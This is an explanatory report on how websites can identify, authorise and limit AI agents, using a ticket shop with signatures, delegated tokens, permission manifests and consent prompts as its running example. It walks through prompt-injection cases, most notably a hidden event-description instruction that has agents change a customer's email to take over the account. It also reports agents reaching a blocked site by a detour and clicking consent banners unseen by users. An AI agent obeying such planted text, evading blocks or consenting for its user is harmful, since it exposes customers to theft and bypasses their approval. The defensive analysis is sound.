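Signature-Agent gives the address where the shop can find the key. Signature-Input lists the signed parts of the request: the method (POST), the site (tickets.example), the path (/orders), a hash of the order and the Signature-Agent entry. It also gives the times when the signature takes effect and expires, in seconds since 1970. This signature lasts for one minute, and Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours.

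The shop then checks the request as follows:

1. It looks for a saved copy of agent.example's keys. If it has none, it downloads the key directory from that domain.
2. It picks the key whose fingerprint matches the one in the request. The key must come from agent.example's own directory, since otherwise an impostor could sign with a different key and simply name agent.example.
3. It assembles the listed parts from the request it received and checks them against the signature. If someone has changed the path from /orders to /account, the check fails.
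4. It confirms that the signature hasn't expired, then hashes the order and compares the result with the signed hash. If someone has changed two seats to four, the hashes differ.

The result of the check is "verified", "invalid" or "unverified". "Unverified" means the shop couldn't complete the check, perhaps because agent.example's server was down. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat this result as one signal among others, because an honest agent's directory can fail too.

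Much of the protection in this example is optional. The draft requires a signature to cover only the Signature-Agent entry and either the site's name or the page's full address. It doesn't require a hash of the body because most automated requests only fetch a page, and agents would have to hash every upload before sending it. But a signature that covers only the site's name and that entry is valid for any request to the site until it expires. Someone who copied one from a harmless search could attach it to an order or a change of email address. They would still need access to the customer's account, but they could pass as agent.example. The shop should therefore refuse an order unless the signature covers the method, the path and the hash of the body.

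Even a fully signed order can be sent again during the minute it is valid. The shop can guard against this by asking the agent to include a nonce, a value used only once, and rejecting any order that repeats one.

Stolen keys are a bigger problem because the draft has no way to revoke a key. The provider can remove a stolen key from the directory, but sites will accept it until their saved copies of the directory expire. The draft's sample directory lets sites keep a copy for 24 hours, so a thief might be able to impersonate the agent for a day. Crawlers may keep using an old robots.txt file for the same length of time.

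The charter in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* limits the working group to websites meant for people, so its scope includes the shop's pages but probably not the shop's MCP server. The shop could still check the same signatures on that server.

### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from agent.example's directory signed the listed parts of the request, but not that the agent behaves well. A ticket tout could register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly while holding half the theatre's seats. If the shop blocked that domain, the tout could register another. Meunier and Major accept this and write that the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

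A signature also doesn't prove that the user consented. If a prompt injection leads an agent to order four front-row seats, its provider's software signs that order as it would a legitimate one. In one of the draft's examples, a user's agent works through a remote browser, and the agent and the browser both sign the request. Even with both signatures, the shop can tell that the browser forwarded something the agent had signed, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

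The shop gains a stable name for each agent, so it can count the seats each one holds, group its records by agent and block one agent without affecting others at the same IP address. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a file in which an agent's provider would also state the agent's purpose and expected request rate. These would be the provider's own claims, but the shop could compare the stated rate with its logs.

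### Who identifies their agents today

The best survey of agents' disclosure is by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They examined 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025 and found:

- 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default, to users or third parties, that they were AI
- 7 published stable user-agent strings and IP ranges that sites could check
- 6 explicitly used user-agent strings like Chrome's, with home or local IP addresses
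- 1, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests

The researchers relied on public information and didn't test how the agents behaved, so an agent may identify itself without any documentation saying so, or fail to follow its documented policy. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The figure of 21 also covers telling people that they are dealing with an AI, not just identifying the agent to websites. Thirteen of the agents were business platforms, which usually leave that disclosure to the companies that use them. The survey is therefore good evidence that outsiders couldn't find out much about these agents, but weaker evidence of how many didn't identify themselves.

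Google has since started to sign a subset of Google-Agent's requests under the address agent.bot.goog, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. It published instructions for checking the signatures in May 2026. Search Engine Land reports that Google advises sites to keep checking IP addresses, reverse DNS (the domain name registered for an IP address) and user-agent strings. For now, a request that claims to come from Google-Agent may be genuine even if it has no signature.

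Most other automated visitors offer even less. *AI agents expose revenue gaps across major websites* (Tarre, 2026) reports D3 Research's finding that 95.8 per cent of 2,175 known agents gave sites only a name to verify them by. Sites could check the other 90 or so. D3 counts services that collect content as agents, so many of the 2,175 are probably crawlers. It also gives an obscure bot the same weight as ChatGPT, so the share of traffic that sites can verify may be much higher than 4.2 per cent.

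### Delegated tokens

Since Web Bot Auth doesn't cover users, the shop needs another way to learn whom an agent acts for and what that person allowed. The simplest option for the customer is to let the agent use their login. The agent then shares the customer's session and can do anything the customer can, including change_email. The shop's records show only the customer. If the agent misbehaves, the shop may have to end the session, which logs the customer out too.

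The customer could tell the agent only to buy tickets, but *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that such instructions can fail and that the site never receives them. In its hypothetical example, a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives it every record, including a specialist's video assessment, which the text-only agent can't process. The agent makes a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat at the end. If the login had included the agent's limits, the portal could have asked for a human to review the video.

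South and colleagues propose an extension of OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two protocols that websites already use for logins. OAuth lets a calendar app read someone's airline bookings without learning their password. In the proposed version, the user logs in with an identity provider such as Google, registers the agent there and gives it permission to act. The site receives three tokens, which are small pieces of signed data:

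- an ID token for the user, as in an ordinary login
- an ID token for the agent, which can also describe its abilities and limits
- a delegation token, signed by the user, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires or where the site can check whether the user has withdrawn it

The ticket shop could start with something simpler and issue the token itself. The agent sends the customer to the shop's login page, the customer approves a list of permissions, and the shop gives the agent a token like this:

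```
{
  "sub": "customer-20417",
  "act": { "sub": "https://agent.example" },
  "aud": "https://tickets.example",
  "scope": "search_events hold_seats buy_tickets",
  "max_total_gbp": 80,
  "exp": 1796475600
}
```

The first line identifies the customer and the second identifies the agent acting for them. Both fields come from an IETF standard for delegation, which Arcjet's *AI Agent Identity and On-Behalf-Of Authorization* describes. The shop added the spending limit field. The token works only at tickets.example and only for one hour. If a prompt injection makes the agent call change_email, the server refuses because that tool isn't in the token's scope. The shop can also cancel the token without logging the customer out.

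An agent could exceed the £80 spending limit by sending two £76 orders at the same moment. Each is under the limit, so a server that checks them separately would accept both. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that sets the money aside before authorising a transaction. After the first order, only £4 would remain, so the second would fail.

A delegated token still can't show that the customer wanted a particular ticket, because it is equally valid for the matinee and the evening performance. *Provable Authority* describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol comes closer to showing this by recording the user's authorisation in a signed mandate tied to the contents of one transaction. The mandate only helps, though, if the user looked at the right details before approving them.

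Convenience also trades off against privacy. If every site issues its own tokens, the user has to log in separately at each one, which South and colleagues compare to setting up a new email program. A central identity provider can reduce this work, but it can then track which sites the user's agent visits. South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials as a more private alternative. These are signed statements from which the user can reveal only the necessary facts, but sites would need new software to check them at scale.

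South and colleagues propose the three-token design but don't report a trial of it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper that the OpenID Foundation published nine months later, still treats authentication and authorisation for widely used autonomous agents as unsolved problems. The shop's simpler token relies on established methods, but it suits an MCP server better than WebMCP, whose tools run inside the customer's own session.

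### Whether agents should have to identify themselves

The main argument for mandatory disclosure is accountability. Staufer and colleagues argue that without signatures, it is much harder to verify an agent's identity or prove what it did. They also consider voluntary reporting insufficient, and Perplexity's refusal to identify its agent to Amazon suggests that some providers won't disclose unless required to. Disclosure would also help honest providers, whose agents otherwise get blamed for what impostors do.

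Critics worry about who will decide which agents are recognised as legitimate. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that the company keeps lists of "verified bots" and "signed agents", and that bot owners apply for both through a form in its dashboard. Akamai, which also handles traffic for other companies' websites, checks signatures and adds validated bots to its own directory. Akamai's customers then choose whether to allow, challenge, delay or block them. If thousands of shops leave that choice on a default setting, a new agent that isn't on the list could be shut out of all of them at once. Nottingham reports a broader concern that every bot might eventually have to authenticate, which would favour large companies and make it harder to introduce new bots.

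The working group's early *DRAFT Charter* already addressed this concern, saying that the design "should not introduce any new 'choke points'" around the identity of bots. The approved charter is milder and only commits the group to considering the burden on bots and sites, "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks". IETF slides for the group distinguish between decisions about access, a choke point the web already has, and control over the roots of identity, which would be a new one.

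The September draft does fairly well on identity, because anyone with a domain can publish a key without asking Cloudflare or Google. It could also help small providers that can't afford their own IP addresses. But each site still decides which agents to allow, and many sites will leave that decision to a network company. The protocol can't prevent such a company from becoming a gatekeeper.

Sites can also discriminate more easily against agents that identify themselves. Nottingham mentions anecdotal evidence that some sites already try to hide commercially sensitive information, such as prices, from bots. D3 Research read the robots.txt files of 5,577 popular sites and found that 693 blocked at least one agent that can shop or act for a customer. Of these, 320 allowed one company's agent while blocking another's equivalent. Only 151 of the 693 had named the agent deliberately. The rest blocked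 it through old blanket rules or inconsistent settings, so much of the unequal treatment may be accidental. D3 looked only at published rules and would have missed any blocking by a firewall.

Treating agents worse gives providers another reason to hide them, so a disclosure requirement would work better if sites also had a duty not to turn agents away merely for being agents. Sites could still limit agents that cause trouble. Nottingham observes that a site can deal with excessive traffic without knowing a bot's identity, provided it judges the bot by its behaviour.

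Loss of anonymity is a more serious problem for people who run their own agents than for those who share an agent with millions of others, because a shared agent's signature identifies only the provider. In the draft's example, Alice's agent signs as agent.alice.example, which could identify her at every site she visits. Meunier and Major warn in the draft against tying keys to individuals, but someone with a personal agent on a personal domain may have little choice.

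*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) offers a possible solution. An organisation called an anchor checks that an agent's operator meets certain conditions and gives the agent an endorsement. The agent then proves to the shop that it has a valid endorsement by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In return, it gets a credential that allows a fixed number of requests. The proof includes a code specific to the shop and the time period, so the agent can't double its allowance by using the same endorsement twice. The shop learns which anchor approved the agent but not which agent it is.

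This allows rate limits but not audits or blocklists, which require the shop to recognise a particular agent. An operator could also obtain several endorsements if registration is cheap. Rescorla and Barnes published the design early for discussion and say it hasn't had much security analysis. The design would suit search_events, where the shop mainly cares about volume. It offers less for buy_tickets, where the customer has to give the shop a name or card details anyway.

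Disabled people who use agents as assistive technology could lose the most from a disclosure rule. Screen readers don't normally announce themselves to websites, so a blind customer can shop without telling the seller about their disability. An agent built for blind users would reveal that disability by signing under its own name. A site that blocked agents would also shut out customers who can't use its pages any other way. Nottingham reports that some people consider finer control over bots an overreach for this reason, and mentions accessibility tools as well as autonomous agents.

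A general-purpose agent reveals much less about whether its user is disabled, because most of its users are not. Specialised assistive agents could protect their users in a similar way by sharing a signature with other agents or using an anonymous credential. Neither method helps if the site rejects all agents, so an exemption for assistive software would have to work without making customers prove that they are disabled.

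On balance, a duty to disclose is easier to justify when an agent holds seats, spends money or changes an account than when it only reads a page. The ticket shop could let unidentified agents search under a modest limit and require a delegated token for the other three tools on its MCP server. Because unidentified agents could still use the ordinary checkout, the shop would also have to limit how many seats each account can hold.

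## Setting permissions

When the ticket shop knows which agent is calling and for whom, it still has to decide what that agent may do. An agent that can look up shows shouldn't automatically be able to spend money, so the shop has to sort its tools by how much damage each could do.

### Sorting actions by consequence

In *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators labelled 4,939 actions on 193 websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Safe actions, such as typing a review without posting it, had trivial effects that the user could undo at once. Low-risk actions, such as adding an item to a basket, had minor, reversible consequences for the user alone. High-risk actions, such as sending an email, had significant or irreversible consequences, often for other people too.

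The tool hold_seats doesn't fit the low-risk category, even though it resembles adding an item to a basket. A hold expires by itself, but nobody else can buy the seats while it lasts. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of how well merchants' websites serve agents. The tests didn't add anything to a cart, partly because apparently harmless actions can reserve scarce stock. The shop therefore has to ask whether anyone can undo an action and whom it harms in the meantime.

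An action's technical type is a poor guide to its consequences. *WebOperator* (2025) lists form submissions among "destructive" actions, but a harmless site search usually submits a form too.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) orders actions mainly by reversibility, from reading records to moving funds. It puts changes to access in a separate class because they are "risk-amplifying" as well as irreversible. By the same reasoning, change_email should rank as riskier than buy_tickets. A mistaken order costs the price of the tickets, but someone who takes over an account by changing its email can place more orders and lock the customer out.

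| Tool | Consequence | Default for agents | When the permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| search_events | Reading | Allowed without a login, at a modest rate | When the shop withdraws it |
| hold_seats | Reversible change that affects other customers | One hold of up to four seats at a time | After an hour, or when the customer cancels it |
| buy_tickets | Spending | One order, up to the customer's limit, with the customer's approval | After that order, or after an hour |
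| change_email | Control of the account | Off, unless the customer confirms one change outside the agent | After that change |

The shop should do this sorting itself. Zheng and colleagues found that leading models in mid-2025 predicted the consequences of an action correctly less than 60 per cent of the time. Newer models are probably much better, but they would still have to infer what the shop already knows. For example, a button labelled "Hold" doesn't show whether the hold lasts ten minutes or until someone cancels it.

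### How agent-permissions.json works

The shop could publish these decisions in a permission manifest, a machine-readable file that lists what agents may and may not do on a site. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called agent-permissions.json, modelled on robots.txt. An agent looks for it at /.well-known/agent-permissions.json, but a page can link to a different manifest that overrides the site-wide one.

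Most of the file consists of resource rules, which cover what an agent does to elements on a page. A rule has up to four parts:

- a verb, such as read_content, click_element or submit_form
- a CSS selector, a pattern that picks out elements (for example, "#buy" means the element whose id is "buy")
- a flag that allows or forbids the action
- optional modifiers, which can cap the rate or the number of simultaneous actions, restrict the time of day or require a person's confirmation

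Action guidelines cover behaviour that a site owner can't tie to one element. Each combines MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD or SHOULD NOT with an instruction in ordinary language. The last part of the file points agents to the site owner's preferred interfaces, such as an MCP server.

The Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group's *agent-permissions.json*, the project's specification on GitHub, adds a setting called "strict". If it is true, agents may do only what the rules allow. If it is false, they may do anything the rules don't forbid. A short manifest for the ticket shop could look like this:

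```
{
  "metadata": { "schema_version": "1.0.0",
                "last_updated": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z" },
  "strict": true,
  "resource_rules": [
    { "verb": "read_content", "selector": "*", "allowed": true },
    { "verb": "scroll_page", "selector": "*", "allowed": true },
    { "verb": "follow_link", "selector": "*", "allowed": true },
    { "verb": "all", "selector": "#search, #search *",
      "allowed": true },
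    { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#seat-map button",
      "allowed": true },
    { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#hold", "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "rate_limit":
        { "max_requests": 1, "window_seconds": 600 } } },
    { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#buy", "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    { "directive": "MUST NOT",
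      "description": "Hold seats for a show the user hasn't asked about." }
  ],
  "api": [
    { "type": "mcp", "endpoint": "https://tickets.example/mcp",
      "description": "Search, hold and buy without using the pages" }
  ]
}
```

The file doesn't mention the email form because "strict" already forbids agents from filling it in.

Suppose an agent has held two seats and its model decides to press the Buy button. The model doesn't touch the page itself. It passes its choice to the agent's browser layer, the ordinary code that operates the browser, and that code can check the manifest first. The Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group's *Agent Permissions Python Library* supports a check like this:

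1. The browser layer fetches the manifest, or uses a saved copy, and confirms that it follows the required format.
2. It identifies the element the model chose, which is the button with the id "buy".
3. It passes the verb click_element and the button to the library, which looks for a matching rule. A rule for a specific verb takes precedence over one for "all", and CSS's own priority rules settle any remaining conflict.
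4. The library returns "allowed", together with the requirement that a person confirm.
5. The browser layer asks the customer and clicks only if the customer agrees.

If a hidden instruction leads the same agent to type into the box with the id "new-email", the library finds no rule that allows it. Because the setting is "strict", the browser layer blocks the action before it reaches the page. Nothing the model writes can override the check, because the check is ordinary code.

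However, the library only reports that a person must confirm. The agent's developer still has to write the code that asks.

### Requests, the agent's own checks and server limits

A site can only request that an agent follow an action guideline. The agent's software adds the guideline to the model's instructions, and the model may misread it or follow other text instead. A resource rule is stronger if the agent's browser layer checks it, but the agent's developer decides whether to add that check. Only the server can enforce a rule on every agent, including those that never read the manifest.

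Checking clicks also leaves gaps, because an agent can often reach the same result in several ways. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of blocking an agent from going directly to the site Hacker News. In preliminary experiments, the agent got there anyway by searching on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result.

They therefore check the browser's requests rather than the agent's clicks. The site publishes an "agent sitemap" that explains what each kind of request does. If the ticket shop's sitemap listed a POST to /orders as a purchase, the browser could apply the customer's £80 limit to it, whichever button or tool produced the request. Their system can also count requests, so an agent can't exceed a $50 limit by checking out two $49 baskets. A prototype Chrome extension blocked prompt injections in a benchmark and added 7.25 to 15 per cent to response times.

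This is a better place for the check than the click, but it still depends on each site writing an accurate sitemap. Iqbal doubts that sites will, since they have been slow to adopt even established security declarations and have often done so incompletely. His alternative, INTACT, works out from the page itself what each element can do and who put it there. On 1,091 real pages with planted attacks, 73.1 per cent of the attacks got through a conventional agent's planner. With INTACT's planner, 12.8 per cent got through, and none of those got further than a request for the user's consent. But INTACT can't determine the shop's policies, such as how many seats a customer may hold.

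The server should enforce a rule if it can detect violations and a violation could harm other customers or cause someone to lose their account. The agent's software has to enforce rules that depend on what happens between the agent and its user.

| Rule | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Don't hold seats for a show the customer hasn't asked about | Manifest | The shop doesn't know what the customer asked for, and the wording needs judgement |
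| Ask the customer before pressing Buy | Agent's software | The shop can't see whether the agent asked |
| Spend no more than £80 | Agent's software, plus the server if the agent has a delegated token | The shop learns the limit only from the token |
| Hold at most four seats at a time | Server | Only the server sees all the holds on an account |
| Change the email address only after the customer confirms | Server | A single breach can cost the customer the account |

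The shop should still publish its server limits in the manifest, so that a well-behaved agent doesn't discover them by running into errors. But the manifest can't express all of them accurately. It limits clicks on the Hold button, not the number of seats held, and it applies to each copy of an agent separately. Under the example manifest, 250 copies could each click once and hold the entire hall without breaking a rule. An agent that picked the wrong seats for a customer would have to wait ten minutes to try again, whereas the server could let it release the first hold and make another.

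### How change_email fails

Suppose a promoter hides an instruction in an event description, telling agents to change the account's email address before they buy. An agent whose browser layer checks the manifest can't fill in the email form. An agent that never reads the manifest submits the promoter's address, and the server accepts the change because the request is correctly formed and comes from a logged-in customer. The promoter then requests a password reset and receives the link at the new address.

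An agent that checks every click might still change the email address if the shop also offers change_email through WebMCP, because the specification's verbs cover actions such as clicking, typing and submitting forms, but not calling a tool. The shop could add a guideline against changing email addresses, but guidelines are the rules that a prompt injection is most likely to defeat. Chrome for Developers (2026) warns WebMCP developers that nobody can guarantee safety inside a language model.

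The server should leave the old email address in place until the customer confirms the change. A confirmation link sent to the old address is better than nothing, but an agent with access to the customer's inbox could open it. A passkey that requires a fingerprint is safer. The shop also needs another route, such as a phone call to its staff, for customers who can't use that method.

### Whether agents would comply if sites told them the rules

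Marro and colleagues distinguish agents willing to follow a site's policies from those that are not. They "suspect that many agents would be compliant if given the opportunity" and point to major search engines' record of following robots.txt. Sites could then welcome compliant agents and concentrate on detecting and blocking the others.

Marro and colleagues make a reasonable argument about incentives. A developer that supports the manifest reduces the risk that sites will block its agents. If popular agent frameworks checked manifests by default, developers would have to deliberately choose to ignore them. The researchers don't expect every site to benefit, and mainly have in mind shops, booking services and reference sites, which earn little from advertising.

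Earlier studies of robots.txt found that companies that promise to comply usually do, but that many bots ignore the file. Staufer and colleagues found that 16 of 30 agents had no clear public statement on robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or how they access websites. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up websites and had AI search services open pages on them between September and November 2026. Anthropic's fetcher read robots.txt before 99.9 per cent of its page requests. They saw no robots.txt requests from OpenAI's fetcher and none that they could attribute to xAI's.

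The test sites' robots.txt allowed everything, so this study measured whether the fetchers read the rules, not whether they obeyed a ban. The researchers also sent a more direct instruction, the Retry-After header, but no service acted on it. An overloaded server can send this header to state how long to wait before trying again.

That result is evidence against the idea that agents misbehave only because nobody has told them the rules. The evidence is weaker for Anthropic, whose fetcher stopped after one server error and so had no retry to delay. OpenAI's retried, and xAI's sent several requests in parallel. All of these fetchers retrieve pages to answer questions. Agents that buy things might behave differently, because their developers have more to lose if a shop bans the agents.

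The plan to block only the remaining agents is also hard to carry out because sites often can't tell which agents are complying. The ticket shop can count holds, but it can't see whether an agent asked its user before buying. An agent in the customer's own browser may look just like the customer, so the shop can't reward or block it based on its behaviour.

Many sites block agents that identify themselves. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues tried to read the home pages of 555 merchants with two programs that declared themselves automated. At 105 sites (18.9 per cent), neither could read the page. The share was 8 per cent for sports and venue sites, the group closest to the ticket shop, and 29 per cent for retailers. In more detailed tests of four large merchants, three blocked the declared programs from their offer pages but let in an AI assistant that worked through a person's ordinary browser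 and didn't identify itself.

This supports Marro and colleagues' complaint that sites use blanket blocking, but it also shows that a manifest alone won't end it, because an agent's compliance makes no difference until the site lets it in. A manifest is most likely to work for agents that sign their requests, because the shop can check each agent's behaviour against the published rules.

### Adoption since January 2026

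Marro and colleagues built the library and a tool that generates manifests, showing that developers can implement the idea. They did not report a trial on live websites, so their argument for adoption relies on incentives. In March 2026, the project's specification was still marked as a work in progress, with nine commits and no releases on GitHub.

Large surveys of websites show no sign that agent-permissions.json has caught on. Cloudflare scanned 200,000 popular domains in April. *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*, by Jesus and Morrison, reports that 78 per cent had robots.txt and 4 per cent used Content Signals, a newer way to state preferences about AI use. The scan didn't check for agent-permissions.json. A crawl of 999,316 domains by the company Maango covered eight kinds of AI policy, and the file wasn't among them. AI Productivity's *Study of 1M Domains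 Finds 90% Have Zero AI Agent Permissions Policy* reports that nine in ten of those domains had no such policy. Some sites may still use the file, but researchers would probably have included it if it were common.

Rival proposals have since appeared. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) suggests an agents.txt file with separate rules for personal agents, subscribers' agents, training crawlers and malicious bots. The server would enforce these rules automatically, using information that agents send about themselves. This improves on a purely voluntary file, but it needs a reliable way to identify agents, because malicious bots will send false information.

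*AGENTS.TXT* (Cardillo, 2026) proposes another file for the same location, /.well-known/agents.txt. This version declares what agents can do on a site, which protocols they can use and how they should log in. If both formats spread, an agent that fetched the file would first have to work out which format it was in.

### How permission manifests go wrong

Redesigns are the most predictable problem. Suppose a developer renames the Buy button's id from "buy" to "purchase", so the rule for "#buy" no longer matches anything. If "strict" is true, compliant agents can no longer buy tickets. If it is false, they can buy tickets without asking anyone, because the rule that required confirmation no longer applies.

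Automated software tests have the same problem, because they also use selectors to find elements. *ReproBreak* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,065 broken tests in which fragile selectors and similar locators caused 73.6 per cent of the failures. Unlike a broken test, which reports an error, a broken permission rule may go unnoticed. Meng and colleagues recommend that developers give important elements a separate identifier that survives redesigns. The shop could also refuse to publish a new version of its website if any rule in the manifest no longer matches an element.

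A rule that names a specific verb overrides a rule for "all" actions, so a developer can lift a ban by accident. For example, a developer might ban "all" actions on the email form and later allow set_input_value everywhere so that agents can fill in other forms. Agents are then allowed to type in the email box too.

Guidelines in ordinary language don't break when a page changes, but agents may interpret them differently. If the shop forbids "bulk bookings", one agent may refuse to buy six tickets for a family while another buys thirty for a school. If the shop has a specific limit in mind, it should state the number. A hostile site could also use its guidelines for prompt injection, as Marro and colleagues acknowledge, so agents should treat the manifest as untrusted text.

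The site's rules may conflict with what the user wants. Perplexity argues that its assistants "work just like a human assistant" and needn't follow robots.txt when they fetch pages for users. By the same argument, an agent could ignore a manifest. The argument is persuasive when a rule only restricts what customers can find out. For example, the shop could forbid agents from reading any element marked as a booking fee, which would make it harder to compare the shop's prices with those at the theatre's own box office. The argument is much weaker for a limit on held seats, because a human assistant who held half the seats would do just as much harm.

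When an agent follows a rule that blocks its task, it should tell the user which rule, so the user can finish the task by hand or complain. The manifest has no field for a site's reasons, so neither the user nor a regulator can tell from the file whether the site is protecting its servers or its income from booking fees. If sites published their reasons, a regulator could check whether they were true.

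The format also can't make exceptions for particular kinds of agents. Marro and colleagues want to help accessibility tools, but a rule that bans agents from filling in a form applies to a blind customer's agent as much as to a ticket tout's. If the site requires confirmation instead, the blind customer can still use the form.

Site owners may choose a blanket ban because it takes less work. Maango found that 11.3 per cent of sites hosted on Cloudflare blocked AI agents, compared with 1.3 per cent of those on Vercel, another hosting company. Cloudflare offers a one-click blocking switch. Some of the gap may exist because owners worried about bots choose Cloudflare, but convenience probably explains much of it. A valid agent-permissions.json file needs only the metadata and "strict": true to forbid agents even to read the site. Booking platforms should therefore supply a usable manifest for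 each kind of page, so that a small theatre doesn't have to choose between writing a dozen rules and banning all agents.

### Why permissions should be narrow, temporary and revocable

A narrow permission limits what a mistake or a prompt injection can do, which is the main advantage of a delegated token over a borrowed login. Jesus and Morrison call lending an agent a logged-in session an "arguably unsafe workaround".

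Permissions should also expire, because customers forget about them. Someone who lets an agent buy tickets for Saturday probably doesn't expect it to still have permission to spend money months later. An hour is long enough for most ticket purchases, and a customer who wants an agent to wait for returned tickets can choose a longer period. The permission to buy should end after one successful order, even if time remains.

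The manifest records when the shop last updated it, but it can't set an expiry date. The current specification rejects unknown fields, so adding one called "expires" would make the whole file invalid. The shop can only use an HTTP header to ask agents not to keep a copy for long. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI largely ignored such headers for ordinary web pages and could keep using an old version for 30 minutes to more than a day.

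Revoking a permission has to work on the server. If a shop discovers that an agent has been buying tickets for the wrong performance, it can change the manifest, but it should also cancel the agent's tokens so that the next order fails. The customer also needs to be able to cancel an agent's access, preferably through a button on an account page that lists each agent, what it may do and when its access ends.

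## Deciding when a person must approve

An agent with permission to buy tickets can still buy the wrong ones, so the ticket shop asks for the customer's approval before it takes payment. A consent prompt, a request that a person approve a specific action before the agent takes it, is valid only if it meets four conditions:

- the person whose money or account is at stake sees it and answers it
- it names the exact action and the full cost
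- refusing takes no more effort than approving
- the action that follows is the one the prompt described

Phones and websites have asked people for permission for years, and many of their prompts failed at least one of these conditions.

### Permission screens, notification requests and cookie banners

Early Android phones listed an app's permissions before installation, and the user could accept them all or not install the app. Even an accurate list did little for users who didn't read or understand it. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 in a laboratory. According to a summary by Egelman (2012), one of the researchers, 17.5 per cent of the survey respondents said they looked at permissions. In the laboratory, 17 per cent looked at them while installing an app, and 42 per cent didn't know they existed. Only 3 per cent of the survey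 respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly.

Websites' requests to send notifications interrupt people, who mostly reject or ignore them. Mozilla reported in 2019 that Firefox users accepted only about 1 per cent of these prompts. In 2020 Google began replacing the pop-up in Chrome with a small icon in the address bar, for people who usually refuse and for sites where few people accept. This works because the site gets no permission if the person overlooks the icon. The ticket shop should also treat silence as a refusal.

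Cookie banners show how much the design of a prompt can change people's answers. Nouwens and colleagues examined banners on popular British websites in 2020 and found that only 11.8 per cent met minimal requirements they drew from European law. They then tested different designs in a small experiment with 40 people. Removing the "reject all" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

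Some sites recorded consent that visitors hadn't given. Matte, Bielova and Santos studied 1,426 European sites that used a common advertising industry consent system, also in 2020. They found that 141 registered consent before the visitor had chosen, and 27 stored consent after the visitor had refused. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* cites a later study of 97,000 EU websites, in which 65.4 per cent of sites with a reject option still set analytics or advertising cookies after a refusal. Visitors can't detect this from the banner, which looks the same whether or not the site follows their choice.

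Regulators have punished some of these practices. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) mentions fines of $170 million for Google and $68 million for Facebook, but reports that manipulative designs are still widespread after more than seven years of enforcement.

Another problem is that agents can answer a consent banner themselves. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) recorded browsing agents clicking consent buttons. In 83 per cent of the clicks it classified as accepting, the agent's stated goal mentioned cookies or consent, so most of these clicks were probably deliberate. The site records the visitor's consent, although the visitor may never have seen the question. An agent could press "Confirm purchase" in the same way.

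### How people respond to agents' requests

Much of the evidence on approving agents' actions comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts. It also described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 users were accepting 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

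Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also had a contractor run an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

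Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in how the comparison came out. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage than real users would. Even so, indifference alone doesn't easily explain such a low refusal rate. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, but they at least seem to read it.

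*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in reviews of code written by agents. The approval rate was 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of a reviewer's reviews than in the first. The changes under review hadn't become smaller, and approval of code written by people fell over the same period. Some reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval can also come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. A provider therefore shouldn't stop asking just because someone has approved ten requests in a row.

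Frequent approval prompts can also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed every action in advance, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't make its effect clear.

Two user studies from 2026 come closer to the ticket shop. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers approve or deny actions involving email, documents and purchasing. In one example, a user wants an auditor to receive "summary totals only", but a hidden instruction leads the agent to put raw invoices in the file. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor, which looks harmless. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions:

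| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
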